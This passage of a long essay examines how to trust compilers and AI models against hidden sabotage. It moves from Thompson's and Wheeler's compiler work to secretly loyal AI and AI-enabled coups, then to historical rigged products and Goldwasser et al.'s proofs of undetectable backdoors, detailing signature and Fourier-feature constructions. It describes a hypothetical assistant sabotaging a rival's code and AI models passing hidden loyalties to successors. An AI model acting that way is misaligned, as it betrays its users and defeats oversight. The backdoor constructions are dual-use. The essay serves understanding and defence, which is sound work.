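Stage 1 and A should behave alike even though their instructions differ. Two C compilers will translate a program that prints 2 + 2 into different instructions, but both versions will print 4. Stage 1 and A are both translations of s, so when each compiles s, the results should be the same. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, T presumably did not put it into stage 1, so stage 1 will not put it into stage 2, and the comparison will fail. For a compiler built by an earlier version of itself, Wheeler uses the earlier version's source in the first stage. He gives a formal proof and demonstrates the method on four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted one.

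The proof depends on several assumptions. T must interpret the language of s the same way the maker's compiler does. The compiler must also be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. This can be hard to arrange. In the simulated Unix, compiling identical code from a file with a different name gave a different executable, because the compiler had stored the file name. The tester must also have justified confidence that T, the computer and the comparison program contain nothing that would affect the test.

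T can satisfy that last assumption even if it is slow, lacks most features, and contains backdoors that don't affect this test. Somebody made T as well, so Thompson's problem could recur, but a tester could write a small compiler for the purpose and never release it, so that a saboteur would have no chance to tamper with it. To escape detection, a saboteur has to corrupt A and every compiler that anyone uses to check it, all in the same way. A customer can therefore be more confident in a compiler than in the company that sold it.

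The test shows only that the executable matches the source, so a maker who writes the backdoor into the source, openly or disguised as innocent code, will pass. Wheeler says that somebody must still review the source, which is hard work but far easier than reviewing an executable. A mismatch does not prove sabotage either, since a stored date or an ordinary defect can cause one. The test also helps only if somebody runs it, and according to *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, almost nobody checks that even openly published programs match their source.

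### What carries over to a trained model

One part of Thompson's attack works on AI almost unchanged. Engineers often use a compiler to translate a trained model into instructions for a particular chip. Schneier (2022), in *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System*, reports that Eleanor Clifford and colleagues added a backdoor during this translation. The training data, the training procedure and the original model were all sound, so a reviewer who checked them would not find the backdoor. Ross Anderson, one of the researchers, concluded that buyers need to know the origin of the entire chain, down to the order in which the model received its training data. The compiler in this attack is ordinary software with readable source code, though, so Wheeler's method can help to check it.

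Companies that publish a model's weights often describe the model as open source, but a reader commenting on Schneier's *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025) objected that the weights are the model's machine code, not its source code. The nearest thing to source code is the recipe, which consists of the training data, the training program, the order of the examples and the random numbers that set the starting weights. To run the equivalent of Wheeler's test, a suspicious customer would repeat the training from the published recipe and compare the resulting weights with the company's.

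Few customers could afford to repeat the training themselves. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) observes that only a few laboratories train the large models on which other developers build, so a customer would also have trouble finding an independent party to repeat it. Even an honest repetition might not produce an identical model. Chips round slightly differently when they add numbers in a different order, and these small differences can grow over a long training run.

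Identical equipment and careful control might solve that, but a deeper obstacle would remain. Wheeler can use an unrelated compiler because a programming language's definition specifies what a program should do, and every correct compiler must follow it. No comparable definition specifies which model should result from training on a collection of text. Two honest laboratories that train on the same data with different programs will get models that behave differently, and neither model is the correct one. If a customer uses the maker's own training program instead, the test loses the independence that made it useful.

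If somebody overcame all this and the weights matched, the customer would know that the weights came from the published data, but would still have to review that data. The equivalent review is easier in Wheeler's case, because people can read source code. Training data is also readable in principle, but *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that innocuous-looking examples can pass on behavioural traits, so inspecting the content is not enough.

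*Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* uses Thompson's attack to argue for mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what a network computes from its internal workings. This is like reading a compiler's executable, which Wheeler considers impractical for large compilers. Researchers may find better tools for networks. If they don't, customers will have no equivalent of the second compiler, and Thompson's suggestion that one must trust the people will be more accurate for language models than it was for compilers.

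### Trust and reliance

Engineers and philosophers use the word "trust" differently. Lecture notes from an NYU computer science course (2025) explain that in security, trusting a component means assuming it is correct, and therefore being in trouble if it isn't. Engineers therefore try to trust as little of a system as possible, though most people would find it strange to minimize trust in their friends.

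In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier starts from the fact that nobody can personally guard everything they care about. She can't always watch over her stamp collection or take her rubber tree on her travels, so she has to leave them with other people, who then have the power to harm them. As a first approximation, she describes trusting someone as accepting that they could show us ill will, or a lack of goodwill, but not expecting them to. In a later lecture, *Trust*, she adds that we believe the people we trust are both competent and well disposed, so we are willing to let them use their own judgement in matters that concern us.

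Reliance requires much less than trust. A burglar may rely on a family to leave for church at ten every Sunday. If they stay home one week, he will be disappointed, but he can't complain that they betrayed him. Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by the possibility of betrayal.

The customer who got slow code from the assistant that hindered rivals had relied on it and was disappointed. If the flaw was an accident, the customer has the same complaint as the buyer of any faulty product. If the company planted it, the customer was also betrayed, and it seems natural to say that the company was the betrayer, since the assistant did what its weights made it do.

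Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that this is always so. He was responding to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had called for "trustworthy AI". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To trust something, in the full sense, is either to count on its goodwill or to hold it responsible for what it does.
2. AI systems have no emotions, and nobody can hold them responsible for their actions.
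3. So nobody can trust an AI system in the full sense.
4. Some philosophers define trust as a rational expectation that something will perform, which an AI system can satisfy, but that is only reliance.

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, a paper on public attitudes to an AI system for use during childbirth, suggests that when people call a technology trustworthy, they may be referring indirectly to those who make and deploy it.

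Ryan places the blame for sabotage correctly but makes reliance sound simpler than it is. If a bridge has carried traffic for years, people can infer that it will probably hold tomorrow, because it works the same way for everyone. But suppose the coding assistant works perfectly on 9,999 projects out of 10,000 and always fails on the remaining one, which is the rival's. The rival cannot learn this from other customers' experience. To rely on the assistant reasonably, it must believe that the company has not singled it out. That is a belief about the company's goodwill, so the rival has to trust the maker, in Baier's sense, before it can reasonably rely on the machine.

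### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Mona Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reject Ryan's first premise. On their view:

1. To be trustworthy is to be disposed to meet one's obligations.
2. A thing that has a function is under an obligation to perform it.
3. AI systems have functions, and some are strongly disposed to perform them.
4. So some AI systems are trustworthy.

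*Beyond the algorithm* presents an account in which goodwill can strengthen trustworthiness but is not necessary for it. An AI system's design functions come from what its designer intended it to do, while its etiological functions come from a history of success. A heart, for example, has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept earlier hearts in existence. A system that is strongly disposed to fulfil both kinds of function is as trustworthy as it could be.

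This view is attractive partly because a machine can be better than its maker. A clockmaker who cheats at cards can still make an accurate clock, and the customer can check it against other clocks, much as Wheeler checks a compiler against another compiler.

Sabotage causes trouble for the second premise. The assistant's designers intended it to help most customers and hinder rivals. If their intentions determine its design function, then it performs that function when it gives a rival bad code, and it would count as untrustworthy if it gave good code instead. Nobody could want "trustworthy" to mean this, since RoboCop would then be at his most trustworthy when his body seizes up in front of the executive he is trying to arrest.

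One possible solution appeals to the assistant's history. Customers keep buying it because it writes good code, so writing good code is plausibly its etiological function, which the sabotage violates. But the company may also keep selling the assistant because it hinders rivals, in which case hindering them could be its function too. Simion and Kelp could reply that only the purpose announced to users counts. That seems the best reply, although whether the assistant is trustworthy would then depend mostly on its maker's promise rather than on a fact about the machine.

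J. Adam Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, raises a related difficulty. He thinks the account explains trustworthiness well for systems that diagnose cancer, which acquire through success the function of representing something correctly. He doubts that it can extend, without unwelcome consequences, to systems that acquire other kinds of function. The coding assistant is probably such a system, since its job is to produce something useful and not only to report how things are. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, defend their account against Carter and three other critics.

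A system's obligations might instead come from the role it plays among people. Whatever its designers intended, an assistant that does a programmer's job would then owe its users what a programmer owes a client, including not sabotaging the work for a third party. This view gives the right verdict on sabotage without assuming that machines have feelings. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) takes a position between those of Ryan and of Simion and Kelp, arguing that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. This also gives the right verdict, but the requirement may be hard to meet because a modern supply chain involves so many people.

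The dispute is partly about what "untrustworthy" means, and a customer can ignore much of it. Both sides can agree that the sabotaged assistant is bad for the rival and that the company wronged the rival. They disagree about whether the assistant is itself untrustworthy or only a tool of untrustworthy people. On either view, good performance in ordinary use does not show whether someone has set the assistant up to fail in a particular case.

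People's trust in a machine is even weaker evidence that it can be trusted. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust*, a small qualitative study whose participants came largely through professional networks in British robotics, distinguishes three things people mean when they talk about trust. Technology may deserve trust because it works, and a human operator may deserve it as a responsible person. A company may also induce trust by calming the public's fears or displaying goodwill, which it can do without changing the machine. An opinion poll measures how willing people are to trust a system. If the assistant's makers installed their backdoor between two polls and kept it hidden, customers would have no reason to answer the second one differently. Thompson's colleagues at Bell Labs presumably trusted their compiler until it started to grow in size.

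### Secret loyalties and political power

A rigged coding assistant can ruin a company's product, and *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the harm a rigged AI system could do to a country. The paper starts from the observation that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign, and employees can talk to journalists. Replacing these people with AI systems removes their opportunity to refuse. If a ruler openly demands that the new systems obey him personally, others can object before the systems are in place, but they can't object to a secret loyalty they don't know about.

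Davidson and colleagues think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also be behind it. The culprit need not start out wanting to rule. The motives they mention include vanity, ideology and a sincere belief that some catastrophe will follow if the wrong people control AI. They don't estimate how many such people there are. Banerjee and Aarne expect executives to be most tempted when the technology suddenly advances sharply.

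Disloyalty in an AI model is worse than ordinary disloyalty because the model can be copied. Someone who wants a thousand spies in an army has to recruit a thousand people, any of whom may report him, whereas corrupting one model corrupts every copy of it. Davidson and colleagues estimate how many copies there could be by taking a forecast that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ calculations per second in 2030, and dividing it by estimates of what a human brain performs, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. This gives between one million and ten billion copies, provided that AI systems by then do as much with each calculation as a brain does. The upper figure is ten thousand times the lower one, so the estimate shouldn't be relied on much. The argument would still hold with far fewer copies, because even ten thousand robots that share one set of weights would all have the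 same loyalty.

They describe a second way for disloyalty to spread, which closely resembles Thompson's compiler. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, an executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation would do the same to the one after. Eventually a loyal model might reach the military, which would have played no part in the original tampering and might inspect only the latest model. Thompson's compiler, however, inserted an exact copy of the same text each time, and a stray byte still spoiled it. A model would have to train a disposition into a different model, so there is less reason to expect a faithful copy.

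In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues conceded that nobody could easily build a secret loyalty into an AI model yet. The deceptive models researchers had trained were crude and easy to expose, and inserting a sophisticated loyalty into a prominent model would have taken so much technical work that somebody would probably notice. They expected automation to remove this protection, because an executive who can give the work to AI systems needs no human accomplices. The protection therefore depends largely on whether people continue to take part in AI development and understand what they see. By 2026, *A research agenda for secret loyalties* described models as increasingly automating the development of their successors and already supporting military targeting.

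Others have doubted that the scheme would be worth the trouble. *Secretly loyal AIs* argues that an actor who planted a loyalty in Claude 4 Opus, a model from 2025, would have gained nothing valuable, because the model was not intelligent enough to do much with it. This argument weakens as models improve. A more lasting doubt comes from a commenter on *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, who suggests that training a model to pursue someone's interests with judgement may take far more data than training it to respond to a trigger. Lamerton and Roger's experiments don't remove this doubt, because they concern narrow loyalties. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also holds that defenders have structural advantages over people trying to plant a secret loyalty.

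A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion of the report, points out that anyone who stages a coup with AI has to trust the AI to hand over power afterwards, and can't easily use people to keep it under control. The plotter may therefore make it easy for a machine with its own aims to take over. Davidson and colleagues accept that this could happen, and think such a coup might succeed for a time before the machines replaced its leader. In *Metropolis*, the robot Fredersen commissioned obeyed somebody else. The same could happen to an executive if his engineers or training methods gave the model a different loyalty from the one he ordered. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could do great damage whether or not the AI stayed loyal.

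Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies publish rules for how their models behave, including a rule that models refuse to help insert secret loyalties, and have several independent groups test whether the models comply. They also want companies to audit the models together with the training data and training code, and to have security that even their own senior executives could not bypass. They say governments should require all this, build up enough expertise to oversee it, and ensure that no single person can direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

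Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a tentative research note, and the agenda on secret loyalties both cover the technical side. The agenda proposes that researchers deliberately build models with secret loyalties to test defences against them. A reader objected that this knowledge would also help attackers. One of the contributors agreed, and suggested publishing studies of such models without explaining how to make them. That would reduce the danger but make the results harder for others to check.

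Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could dismantle many of the safeguards while seizing power. They put more hope in safeguards that no one person can remove, such as government oversight, and recommend that armies buy AI systems from several independent suppliers. The agenda adds that the tools for evaluating a system should come from a different source than the system itself. Both recommendations follow Wheeler's reasoning that a saboteur should have to corrupt several unrelated things at once. They work only to the extent that the suppliers are unrelated, and two companies may not be if they build on the same base model or train on text that the same model wrote.

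## Earlier machines that were secretly rigged by their manufacturers

Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments during the Cold War, belonged to the American and West German intelligence services. Many of its customers chose it because a Swiss company was presumably independent of both superpowers. It is the longest-running case on record of a maker rigging its own product. Three other possible cases, which also did not involve AI, are a random-number standard, a range of diesel cars and a fleet of Polish trains. The evidence for these varies, and the manufacturer of the trains denies the accusation.

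### Crypto AG

A cipher machine of this kind uses a secret key to produce a long stream of apparently random characters, which it combines with the message. The recipient's machine uses the same key to produce the same stream and remove it. An eavesdropper who can work out the stream can read the message. Crypto AG sold machines whose streams looked random but had regularities that the US National Security Agency (NSA) knew how to exploit, because it had helped to design the machines. According to a Washington Post story reprinted in the Daily Herald, the company made secure models for friendly governments and rigged ones for others. The agencies still had to intercept the messages, but the rigging could reduce months of codebreaking to seconds.

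A customer who tested a rigged machine would have found that it encrypted and decrypted correctly. The weakness was always present, so there was no trigger to set off by accident, and only someone who knew about it could use it. The owners also hid their identity. The CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, signed their agreement in Munich in 1970, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020), and their intermediaries included a Liechtenstein law firm. Most employees did not know whom they worked for, so managers had to stop honest engineers from making the product too secure. The Post describes how Mengia Caflisch, an engineer who joined in 1978, designed an algorithm that the NSA could not easily break. Managers halted production after 50 machines and sold those to banks.

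Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher equipment, dates the joint ownership from 12 June 1970 and the CIA's sole ownership from 30 June 1994. The CIA sold the company in 2018, so the arrangement lasted almost 48 years.

The operation nearly collapsed in 1992, when Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, on suspicion of espionage and held him for nine months. According to the American magazine Coffee or Die, he was released on $1 million bail, and the company dismissed him after disputes that included his claim that the machines were rigged. Journalists investigated, and in 1995 the Baltimore Sun published a detailed account of the rigging. The company denied it and stayed in business. Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) points out that the rigging was therefore already known when the Post and the German broadcaster ZDF published their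 story in February 2020. They had obtained the CIA's own classified history of the operation, which left little doubt that the machines had been rigged.

After the CIA had taken its profits and left, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that the Swiss intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, and had benefited from the arrangement. Swissinfo reports that ministers then in office learned of this only in autumn 2019. The inquiry's report, GPDel (2021), criticises an earlier head of the service for refusing to take responsibility when confronted with the matter, and the service for playing it down. According to SecurityWeek, the inquiry also held the government partly responsible, because the company had exported "vulnerable" machines for years.

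### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys. It gets most of them from a generator, a formula that turns a short random seed into a long sequence. Anyone who can predict the sequence can work out the keys. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved four generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, which is suspected of designing it so that the agency could predict its output.

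The generator relies on two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point on the curve. This is easy to do, but nobody has published a practical way to work backwards from the two points to the number. Write x(A) for the first coordinate of a point A. The generator keeps a secret number s, and at each step it

1. replaces s with x(sP), and
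2. outputs x(sQ), calculated with the new s, after removing 16 of its 256 bits.

Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number e such that P = eQ. This is easy to arrange by picking e first and calculating one point from the other. The person who holds e can recover the point sQ from an output and multiply it by e. Since e × sQ = s × eQ = sP, the result is the point from which the generator will take its next secret number, so that person can calculate every later output. The missing 16 bits leave 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can quickly check against the next output. Everyone else would have to find e from P and Q, which is impractical.

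NIST had published the whole specification, and only e would have been secret. Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, presented the problem at a conference in August 2007. They chose their own points, kept the corresponding e, and predicted the generator's output. They said they were not accusing NIST of having done this on purpose. The generator remained an approved standard for more than six years after their talk.

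Their demonstration proves that whoever chose P and Q could have kept e, but not that anyone did. The evidence that someone did is circumstantial. The NSA supplied the points without showing how it had produced them. Designers can remove this kind of suspicion by deriving a constant from a public starting value with a published method. In a 2004 email that NIST later released, a member of the drafting group wrote that the NSA had vetoed doing this for Q. In September 2013 the New York Times reported, based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Three months later Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator.

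These facts make a deliberate backdoor by far the most likely explanation. But nobody has published e, and the NSA could hardly prove that it doesn't have the number.

NIST advised against using the generator within days of the Times report and later withdrew it. In December 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues showed in 2016 that somebody had replaced the Q in Juniper's version of the generator in 2012. If the intruder knew the matching e, they could decrypt traffic that Juniper's customers believed was private. The generator's design already had room for a backdoor, so the intruder only had to change a constant.

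### Volkswagen

Volkswagen rigged the software that controlled the engines in its diesel cars. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers and a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds. The software recognised the test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the engine gave off far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

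Volkswagen's software recognised when a car was being tested, so the cars could exceed emissions limits almost all the rest of the time, without needing a rare trigger. According to the facts Volkswagen admitted in its American criminal case, engineers came to suspect around 2012 that some cars were breaking down because they had stayed in test mode on the road. They added the steering-wheel check so that the software would recognise tests more reliably.

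Volkswagen sold the rigged cars in the United States from the 2009 to the 2015 model year, so the deception lasted about seven years there. It ended because of a study that was not designed to detect fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid a team at West Virginia University to compare the on-road emissions of European diesels sold in the United States. The team drove the cars with portable instruments on board, taking a Volkswagen Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. It reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the American limit for nitrogen oxides by 15 to 35 times and the Passat by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed laboratory tests in California, so a broken part was an unlikely explanation.

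Excess emissions on the road still did not prove intent, and Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It also recalled cars for a software update that did little to reduce the emissions. California's regulator kept testing, and it and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made clear that they would not approve the 2016 models without an adequate explanation. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015. The EPA said the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, and its first notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the rigged software. The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, and the scandal has cost it more than €30 billion. American and German courts have convicted several former employees.

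Moritz Contag and colleagues later extracted the engine software and found the test conditions in it. They reported in 2017 that the software compared the distance a car had covered with the distances the official tests would require. The documentation presented this as a matter of engine acoustics, so an engineer who came across that label would have had little reason to be suspicious.

### Newag

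Newag, a Polish manufacturer, delivered 11 Impuls trains to the regional railway Koleje Dolnośląskie in 2017. Four years later the trains needed a major overhaul. Newag bid for the work, but an independent workshop, SPS Mieczkowski, won it with a lower price. By April 2022 the trains in its care would not start. SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who extracted the software from the trains' computers. Gizmodo reports that they took their findings to the authorities that year.

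The researchers say they found code that simulated failures when it detected servicing. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026), an article that openly sides with the researchers, describes two of the alleged mechanisms. One locked a train that had stood idle for too many days, and the other used satellite positioning to detect when a train was at an independent workshop. Rollingstock World, a trade publication, adds that trains reportedly failed to start after a million kilometres, and that several stopped working after 21 November 2022.

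If this is right, the code was well hidden. Trains stand idle for weeks during an overhaul, so a lock triggered by idleness would mostly affect trains in workshops, and the owner would naturally blame the workshop. There is no agreed date for when such code was first installed. The public learned of the allegation in December 2023, six years after the railway received its trains.

Newag's position statement *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) denies that the company ever introduced anything meant to cause breakdowns or stop competitors from servicing its trains. It argues that maintenance makes up only about 5 per cent of Newag's business, while unreliable trains would damage its reputation and lose it orders. It also claims that the railway never bought a licence for the control software, that SPS took on work without the necessary software or competence, and that the researchers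 broke the law and endangered passengers by tampering with a safety system.

A workshop without the manufacturer's software might well fail to restart a complicated train, even without sabotage. But that would not explain code that checks whether a train is at a competitor's premises, so the dispute comes down to whether the code exists and what it was for. Newag's suggestion that tampering may have caused faults doesn't explain much either. In its own chronology, the railway asks for help with a dead train before any hackers are mentioned, and Newag concedes that the hackers' intervention got the trains running. Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that the company has since acknowledged that the researchers did not modify the trains' software.

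The argument from motive is weaker than it looks, because even 5 per cent of a large business is worth having. According to the researchers' summary of a later Chaos Computer Club talk, *We've not been trained for this*, operators told parliamentary meetings that they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which took Newag ten minutes. The researchers are not neutral, though, since a competitor of Newag hired them and Newag is suing them.

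Newag says it has commissioned an audit of the software and that an independent expert from a scientific institution did not find the mechanisms, according to wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*. A court-appointed expert with access to the software as it was in 2022 would be more persuasive than either side's expert.

Two of Newag's lawsuits against SPS and the researchers were still running in spring 2026. In Warsaw, Newag is seeking more than 6.4 million złoty for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and in Gdańsk more than 5.1 million, chiefly for damage to its reputation. It has also taken legal action against Paulina Matysiak, a member of parliament who spoke about the trains. A court in Tarnów rejected a civil suit against her because of her parliamentary immunity, according to wPolityce's *Chcą odebrać immunitet Matysiak!*, and Newag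 has asked parliament to lift that immunity.

Prosecutors in Kraków are investigating whether someone deceived the users of several dozen Newag trains and caused them financial loss, as Bilewicz (2024), then acting National Prosecutor, confirmed to the speaker of parliament. Do Rzeczy's *Polska firma chce odebrania immunitetu poseł Matysiak* reports that the investigation is still open and that no Newag employee is formally accused.

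### Leaks, measurements and reverse engineering

Leaked documents can show intent, which is rarely clear from examining a machine. The CIA's history settled a quarter-century argument about Crypto AG, and the Snowden documents led NIST to act on a weakness that mathematicians had explained six years earlier. But outsiders can't arrange a leak, and one may come after the operation is over.

The West Virginia team measured emissions from Volkswagen's cars without examining the company's software or relying on information from its employees. The team had a legal limit for nitrogen oxides to compare its results against and an instrument that could measure them. There is no comparable standard for how good a coding assistant's answer to a particular customer should be. A suspicious customer could still use a similar method by sending the same request from several accounts, only some of which appear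 to belong to a rival, and comparing the answers.

Reverse engineering, or taking a product apart to work out how it functions, can identify the condition that triggers the behaviour, as Dragon Sector says it did. It worked on trains and cars because their software, unlike a language model's weights, consists of instructions that a skilled person can recover and read. Researchers who have trained models to behave differently under a trigger know what they planted, but someone given such a model does not.

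Each method also depended on someone having a reason to look. SPS had trains that would not start, and the researchers in West Virginia had a grant to study something else. Crypto AG's customers had less reason to look because their machines worked.

### Motive and the cases nobody found

Crypto AG and Volkswagen show that large, respectable makers have rigged their products for ordinary reasons. In Crypto AG's case, the intelligence services wanted to read other countries' messages. Volkswagen wanted to sell diesels in the form it thought customers would buy, but in that form they could not meet the American emissions limit. Newag's claim that it had nothing to gain is relevant but not decisive, because Volkswagen also had a reputation to protect and risked it.

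These two cases also weaken the assumption that a plot with many participants will soon come out. Davidson and colleagues rely on coworkers noticing when somebody tries to give a model a secret loyalty. At Crypto AG, employees did notice that something was wrong with the machines, but the scheme outlasted them. At Volkswagen, engineers and their supervisors understood the software, but outsiders exposed it. Employees may be more willing to report a plan to seize a country than a plan to cheat on an emissions test, but these cases give no reason to count on it.

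The known cases cannot show how common such rigging is, because nobody knows what fraction of rigged products is detected. Four discoveries imply about eight rigged products if investigators catch half of them, but about four thousand if they catch one in a thousand. Discovered cases also over-represent schemes that were clumsy, that many people knew about, or that affected something an outsider could measure. If Crypto AG's salesman had never been arrested and its owners had not written a history, its rigging would not be publicly known.

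To estimate how common rigging is, investigators would have to examine products they had no particular reason to suspect. Germany's motor transport authority tried something close to this after the Volkswagen scandal, when it tested 53 diesel models from many manufacturers and found questionable emissions in 22. The manufacturers generally replied that their software reduced the emissions controls in cold weather to protect the engine, which European law allowed in some circumstances. So even after a systematic survey had counted the cars with high emissions, officials still had to argue over how many of the makers had meant to cheat.

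## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found by testing

The West Virginia team exposed Volkswagen because its instruments could detect what the company was hiding. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a maker can plant backdoors in some AI models that testing cannot find, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions are true. They describe one backdoor that works in almost any model but may be visible to someone who reads the weights, and another that stays hidden even from someone who reads them but works only in a simple kind of network.

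Their example is a bank that pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the model on old applications it held back and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it sells this service to applicants. Testing the model on more old applications won't help the bank, because none of them contains the right digits.

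### What "undetectable" means

The bank's model is a classifier, a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. The input x is a list of numbers describing an applicant, and the label is +1 for "approve" or −1 for "refuse". Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first trains the classifier and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to turn any input x into a slightly different input x′ that gets the opposite label.

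A backdoor is undetectable if the rigged classifier is computationally indistinguishable from one that honest training would have produced. Suppose a testing program, A, receives a classifier of unknown origin and outputs 1 if it judges the classifier to be rigged. For every efficient A, the difference

|Pr(A outputs 1 on a rigged classifier) − Pr(A outputs 1 on an honest one)|

must be negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security, such as the length of the key. "Negligible" means that the difference eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and one over every other fixed power of n. Such a tester accuses honest makers almost exactly as often as guilty ones. The definition covers every efficient test, including tests that nobody has invented yet, but not testers with unlimited computing time.

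### A backdoor that needs a signature

A digital signature scheme uses two keys. The holder of the secret signing key can compute a signature, a string of bits that depends on the message, and anyone with the public verification key can check whether a signature is valid for a message. Nobody without the signing key can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

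Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simpler backdoor that uses no signatures. The saboteur divides the numbers in the input into n groups and chooses a secret string of n bits. For each group, the altered network works out whether the count of non-negative numbers is odd or even. If all n results match the secret bits, the network gives the label the saboteur wants, and otherwise it gives its original label. The saboteur can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. For anyone else, an input matches with probability 1 in 2ⁿ. If n is 128:

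- 2¹²⁸ is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so one guess succeeds with probability of about 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹.
- A billion guesses succeed with probability of about 10⁹ × 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹, or 3 in 10³⁰.

A tester who had made a billion guesses every second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding a match.

This version has the weakness that the secret string is in the network, so anyone who reads the weights can copy it. Signatures solve this problem. The saboteur treats each input as having three parts: w, which is most of the application; y, a single bit that specifies the desired answer; and σ, some space for a signature. The altered classifier then follows two rules:

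1. If σ is a valid signature of (w, y), return the label that y specifies.
2. Otherwise, return the original classifier's label.

To get a loan approved, Snoogle sets y to "approve", signs the application and writes the signature into unimportant digits. The network contains only the verification key, which cannot be used to make signatures. A tester who found an input on which the altered and original classifiers disagreed would have forged a signature, which by assumption no efficient tester can do.

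Even a tester who can read the weights couldn't produce an input that sets off the backdoor. Such a tester may well notice the verification procedure, though, which would be excellent evidence of tampering, so the proof of undetectability covers only testers with black-box access. The signatures also protect Snoogle's business, because an applicant who has bought one altered application can't use it to make others.

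Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor either. It usually works by gradient descent, which slightly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the model's errors. The verification procedure outputs "no" on every input the bank has, and slightly changing its weights doesn't change that, so gradient descent typically leaves them as they are. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make a whole network immune to fine-tuning, by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing one weight can affect only one copy, so it can't change the vote, and gradient descent leaves every weight as it is. But a customer might get suspicious of a model that no amount of training could change.

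This backdoor works only if the saboteur can get the secret into the input. The company whose coding assistant hinders rivals can't count on that, because a rival won't sign its own requests. Unless the company can slip signed text into something the assistant reads, it needs a trigger that the rival's files already contain, such as the rival's name, which a tester could also type in. Even if the company stored the name in scrambled form, the tester could try a list of likely targets. So the theorem doesn't show that every kind of backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made by data poisoning probably fall short of their standard of undetectability, because existing statistical methods can detect the traces.

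### A backdoor in the random numbers

The backdoor that resists white-box inspection works in networks that use random Fourier features, a method from 2007. Such a network has one layer of units between the input and the answer. Each unit has its own list of random numbers, gᵢ, drawn from a bell curve, and a random shift, bᵢ. It multiplies each number in the input by the corresponding number in gᵢ and adds up the results, which gives a total written ⟨gᵢ, x⟩. It then adds the shift and takes a cosine. The classifier's label is the sign of a weighted sum over all the units:

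h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Training sets only the weights wᵢ. The random numbers stay as they were at the start.

The saboteur trains the network by the prescribed method on the prescribed data and cheats only in drawing the random numbers. The key is a secret list, s, and the saboteur draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is extremely close to a whole number plus a half. The saboteur adds s to the input to activate the backdoor. If ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1 in some unit and ⟨g, s⟩ is 3.5, adding s changes the unit's output from cos(0.2π), or 0.81, to cos(7.2π), or −0.81. Every unit's output changes sign in this way, so the whole sum does too, and a refusal becomes an approval. Most of the numbers in s can be zero, so most of the application stays the same.

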